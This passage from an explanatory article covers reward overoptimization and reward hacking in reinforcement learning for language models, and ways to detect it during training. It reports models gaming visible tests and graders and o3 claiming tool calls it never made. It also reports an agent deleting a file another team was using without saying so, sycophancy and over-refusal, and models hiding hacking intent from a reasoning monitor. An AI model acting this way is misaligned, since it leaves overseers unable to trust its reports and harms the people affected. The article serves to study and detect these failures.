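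Lambert considers the incident a case of overoptimization in which the feedback signal overpowered the main rewards. His intuition is that RL always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to improve. OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its account compares the finished update with the previous version and gives no series of quality measurements from the training run. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the model first improved and then got worse, or whether the new mix of rewards encouraged flattery from the start. In the second case, stopping earlier would have reduced the flattery, but there would have been no peak in quality to find. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so the public evidence doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. Although the incident doesn't provide a measured overoptimization curve, it is good evidence that a real proxy can mislead a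 well-equipped developer.

### Do verifiable rewards remove the problem?

A verifiable reward avoids the most obvious weakness of a learned score, because a program that checks whether an answer equals 42 will not give extra credit for confidence, length or a strange repeated word. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization, and the math experiment by Ackermann and colleagues supports his view. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the tenth lecture of his 2026 course, he adds that the KL penalty is therefore playing a smaller role.

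Lambert notes that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty. This is weak evidence that overoptimization is no longer a danger, because GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up learning.

Verifiable rewards can still leave out much of what people want. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a post from April 2025, discusses a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to use tools such as web search. Lambert placed it in the third of three eras of overoptimization:

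| Era | What goes wrong, according to Lambert | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RL for control | Simulated environments are brittle and tasks unrealistic | A simulated cheetah turns cartwheels instead of running |
| RLHF | Reward functions are poor | A chatbot repeats random tokens |
| RL with verifiable rewards | Models become very effective but stranger | o3 reports actions that it never took |

The o3 example came from the research group Transluce. Lambert guessed that a checker had sometimes counted a fake tool call as real during training, and that the model had then learned to make more fake calls. His explanation is plausible, but he had no access to the training run. He also cited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that o3 could work independently on longer tasks than other models of the time but tended to hack its scores.

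In his o3 post, Lambert uses "overoptimization" more broadly than Schulman did, to mean what happens when an optimizer is stronger than the environment or reward function it learns from. He thought the new kind made models worse at language and at explaining themselves, but did not worsen outcomes. By Schulman's definition, o3 would be overoptimized only if the true objective includes clear and truthful explanations. For most users it probably does, but a test of final answers would not detect the decline in explanations.

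By 2026, Lambert had shifted his emphasis to reward hacking. He says in the ninth lecture that the problem now shows up in verifiable and agentic tasks, where models exploit "graders, test harnesses, and tools" instead of solving the task. For example, if a coding agent's reward depends on passing a set of visible tests, it can write a program that recognizes those tests and returns the expected answers. The tests still run correctly, but passing them no longer means that the program works.

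Counting such cases is difficult because people and model judges both miss some of them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but not for ones that nobody anticipated.

The amount of cheating also depends heavily on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Vaid changed what the agents saw, not their training, so even a large difference in cheating between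 two tests need not reflect a difference in training.

The broadest public comparison of current models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

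| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

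Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for chance to explain. Cheating is still common in some recent models, though the low rates at the top show that it isn't inevitable in a capable agent. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

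The tracker, however, measures cheating in finished models, not a decline in quality during training. A model with a high rate may have cheated just as often before reinforcement learning, and one with a low rate may have cheated more in the middle of training until its developer intervened. To find out, a developer would have to run the same test on checkpoints from different points in training.

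## How can a researcher detect it during a run?

The curves a training program plots by default are of little help, because the loss can fall and the reward can rise while the answers get worse. Bajaj points out in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) that the human comparisons that would reveal this do not run alongside training. A researcher who wants a warning has to add other measurements.

### A second reward model

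Another reward model can stand in for the human judge, as long as the policy never trains against it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one model and scored the answers with both. The scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the model used in training gave clearly higher scores than the other. In further tests with reward models of seven sizes, the larger ones were harder to exploit.

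To repeat this check, a researcher samples answers to a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint, scores them with both models, and subtracts each model's average score at the start of training, because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. If the training model's average has risen by 3 points and the other model's by 2, the gains correspond to win rates of 95% and 88% against a typical starting answer. The gap suggests that part of the gain comes from errors specific to one model, but it doesn't show that quality is falling, since the second score is still higher than it was at the start. A fall in the second score is a stronger warning.

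Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than disagreement because both learned from the same labelers, and Bai and colleagues warn that they may fail in the same ways. Training the second model on comparisons from different labelers would make it a stricter check. Splitting the data also leaves each model with half as many comparisons, which makes the training reward easier to exploit. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from a later run, the policies improved during training, but the workers' ratings did not match the reward model's predictions.

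The same project found a check that needs only one reward model. In an earlier phase, many policies told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues split the policy's scores by prompt type and compared them with the scores of the human comparison data. On harmlessness prompts, the policy's scores were at the far upper end of that data, where the reward model had seen few examples. On helpfulness prompts, they were in the normal range. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness while helpfulness could still improve, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

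### KL divergence from the starting model

The usual estimate of KL divergence compares the log-probabilities of whole answers under the policy and the starting model. Some training libraries log the average per token instead. For a 100-token answer, the average is a hundred times smaller, so values from different projects may not be comparable.

Lambert says a very large KL value usually means a bug, but a bug can also be present without one. Bajaj describes an error in TRL, a popular open-source training library, that corrupted part of the KL calculation while the loss fell normally. A contributor found it only by comparing the code with a published specification. A rising KL curve is not necessarily a bad sign. Lambert shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty, in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL divergence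 rose and then fluctuated. He calls this a healthy shape.

KL divergence can locate the decline only for a team that has already measured quality at several KL values with the same starting model, reward model and algorithm. That team can then steer later runs toward the best value. Lambert describes a method for this from 2019, in the first work to apply RLHF to language models. It adjusts the penalty's strength λ during training:

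$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

If the KL divergence is 50% above the target, the error term reaches its limit of 0.2 and the penalty grows by 2%. Runs with different random seeds end up at about the same KL divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

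Even a well-chosen target can miss some problems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on its total KL divergence.

Teams also used to get the KL curve without extra work, because the KL penalty required computing it. GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax all train without a penalty, and Lambert notes that the Kimi recipes do not use a reference model. A team that follows these recipes has to keep a copy of the starting model and run sampled answers through it separately to track KL. Long agent tasks can also cause a different kind of drift. *Tmax* (2026) presents a recipe for training a 9-billion-parameter agent to work in a computer terminal. According to Lambert, the main difficulty was a mismatch between the policy that generated the text and the policy that the algorithm was updating. Training became less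 stable when tasks ran past 10 turns, but this instability did not appear in tasks with fewer than five. KL divergence from the starting model does not measure this mismatch, so the team has to plot it separately.

It also helps to track entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma model to write database queries. Without a KL penalty, the model's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy leveled off early. A small penalty during the first 80 steps slowed the fall, and accuracy kept improving for longer. Low entropy means the policy has nearly stopped trying new answers, which can happen with or without reward hacking.

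### Held-out evaluations at checkpoints

The most direct way to detect overoptimization is to track a score that training does not optimize, such as one based on unit tests, known answers or human comparisons. The researcher saves the policy at regular intervals and tests each saved version on the same prompts with the same settings. If this score falls while the reward rises, the policy's quality has probably passed its peak.

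One low score may be due to chance, so the researcher needs a rule for when to stop. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping after two declines in a row and keeping the best checkpoint so far. They tested this on a simulated cloud service that trains models for many customers. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through, then fell. In the rest, it kept improving.

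| Stopping rule | Precision: share of stopped runs that had a real decline | Recall: share of declining runs that the rule stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Training loss was a poor signal because it leveled off at about the same point in good and bad runs. The false-alarm figures look slightly too low. A rule that stops every RLHF run must stop 100% of the healthy ones, but the reported figure is 64.5%, so the calculation seems to include other kinds of training job. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the two-decline rule's false-alarm rate would be about 2.3%.

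The larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues modeled the declining runs on the 2022 scaling laws, so their results show that the rule can find such a peak when there is one, but not how often real runs have one. They say the main missing test is on records of real training runs. Their healthy runs also improved to the end, whereas a real run may level off. On such a plateau, three consecutive noisy scores come out in descending order one time in six. Over six evaluations, the number that fits their default schedule, the chance of at least one such streak is about 52%. Stopping on a plateau does little harm, but recording the run as overoptimized would be a mistake.

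More frequent evaluation helped considerably in the simulation:

| Time between evaluations, as a share of the run | Planned computing time saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

With evaluations only every 30%, there is rarely time for two declines after the peak. The size of the test matters as well. For a test of n questions on which the model's true accuracy is p, the standard error is

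$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 questions and 0.01 with 2,500. In the simulation, noise of 0.01 caused no errors. Noise of 0.05 lowered precision to 91.3% and recall to 88.9%, and noise of 0.12 lowered them to 81.1% and 69.6%.

Evaluations can also disagree about which checkpoint is best, as they did for Olmo 3. The Ai2 team passed over the checkpoints with the highest chat scores, which seems sensible because length easily inflates such scores. The team still used AlpacaEval with its length correction. *Olmo 3* (2025) says the team replaced AlpacaEval's judge with GPT-4.1, partly for reliability and partly because this cut the judge's cost by about 90%.

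### Reading the answers

When a score falls, someone has to read samples to find out what has gone wrong. With a fixed set of prompts, they can compare each checkpoint with the starting model. Lambert lists the typical signs in early chat models: stock phrases such as "Certainly!", repetition, hedging, too many apologies, flattery and refusals of harmless requests. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds markdown formatting and emojis. Most of these are easy to count. A researcher can track the average length, the share of answers that open with the same words, and the share of harmless prompts that the policy refuses. To measure flattery, they can include prompts that state a false opinion and count how often the policy agrees.

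These counts don't prove overoptimization, since a longer or better formatted answer may also be a better one. The 2026 survey describes a stress test by Shihab and colleagues that can help tell the difference. The test changes the formatting of the policy's answers in one set of edits and damages their meaning in another. If the reward changes a lot with the formatting but only a little when the meaning is damaged, recent gains in reward probably come from presentation.

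An experiment on legal questions illustrates how several signals can behave in one run. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no questions about the law. Their proxy reward was a hand-written formula, not a learned reward model. It counted citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and correct answers earned nothing. They reported three checkpoints from the first tenth of the run:

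| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The model got 42 questions right, then 37, then 28. The standard error of the accuracy is about 0.05, so the drop to 37 could easily be chance. The total drop of 14 questions is harder to attribute to chance, and the two-decline rule would have stopped the run at step 45. The KL divergence would not have revealed a problem. Even if the logged figure is a per-token average, the total is only about one nat for a 136-token answer, the average length near the start. By the end of training, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%.

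The samples show that this happened because most responses were cut off before the final answer. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and generation stopped at 256 tokens. Because the reward favored length, the average response grew to about 250 tokens. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. A test with a higher token limit would help settle that.

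This was a single run with an unusually bad reward, and accuracy started at chance and did not improve before it fell, so it is a clear case of reward hacking but doesn't quite fit Schulman's pattern of getting better and then worse. The most useful lesson may be the failure of a monitor that Sahoo and Shenk designed. Their score for how lawyerly an answer looked depended almost entirely on length, which was also rewarded in training. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and no longer separated good answers from bad ones. Their check for plausible citations passed all 12 case names it found, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Counting words helps to explain a decline that another test has found, but a quality score built from the same features as the reward will tend to rise with the reward.

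### Testing the reward model before the run

A weak reward model is easier to replace before training than halfway through, but the usual test, accuracy on a fixed list of comparisons, only loosely predicts what happens in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and concluded that accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimization. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on Lambert's original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

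*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert helped build, is a harder successor to RewardBench. It contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling.

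The link with PPO was much looser. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models and found that the benchmark could identify the poor ones, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because their training prompts differed from those in the PPO run, or because they started from a different model than the policy did. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, a Tülu 3 model, although both descend from the same Llama base model. They describe a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. They also report the best checkpoint of each PPO run, so their comparison measures peak quality, not how soon or how steeply quality fell afterward.

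In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) address that question more directly by studying which benchmark designs predict the degree of overoptimization. They recommend using answers from many different models, making several comparisons per prompt, and keeping right and wrong answers as similar as possible apart from correctness. But the designs that best predicted overoptimization were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance, so Kim and colleagues advise benchmark designers to treat the degree of overoptimization as a tool rather than the goal.

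### Costs, and the risk of a new proxy

Human comparisons of checkpoints are the best check on a chat model, but they are slow and expensive, which is why Bai and colleagues turned to a second reward model. The second model needs its own comparisons, which the main reward model then cannot use. Surface counts take almost no computation, and KL divergence takes an extra pass through the starting model. Held-out evaluations take computing time but can also save it. In the EvalStop simulation, testing every 5% of a run shortened the average job by 23%, including the time for evaluations, because bad runs ended sooner.

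Choosing a checkpoint by its evaluation score also causes overoptimization, on a smaller scale. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will overstate the true quality by about 0.08 on average. The bias grows as a team compares more checkpoints, settings and runs on the same test.

Training directly on a monitor is riskier still. The 2026 survey cites experiments by Baker and colleagues, who used one model to detect reward hacking in coding tasks by reading another model's written reasoning. This worked well until they made the monitor's output part of the reward. The models then kept exploiting the tests but learned to hide their intent to do so when writing out their reasoning.

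A partial remedy is to keep one evaluation out of every decision during the run and use it only on the final checkpoint. If the result is bad and the team trains again, they will need a new evaluation for this purpose.
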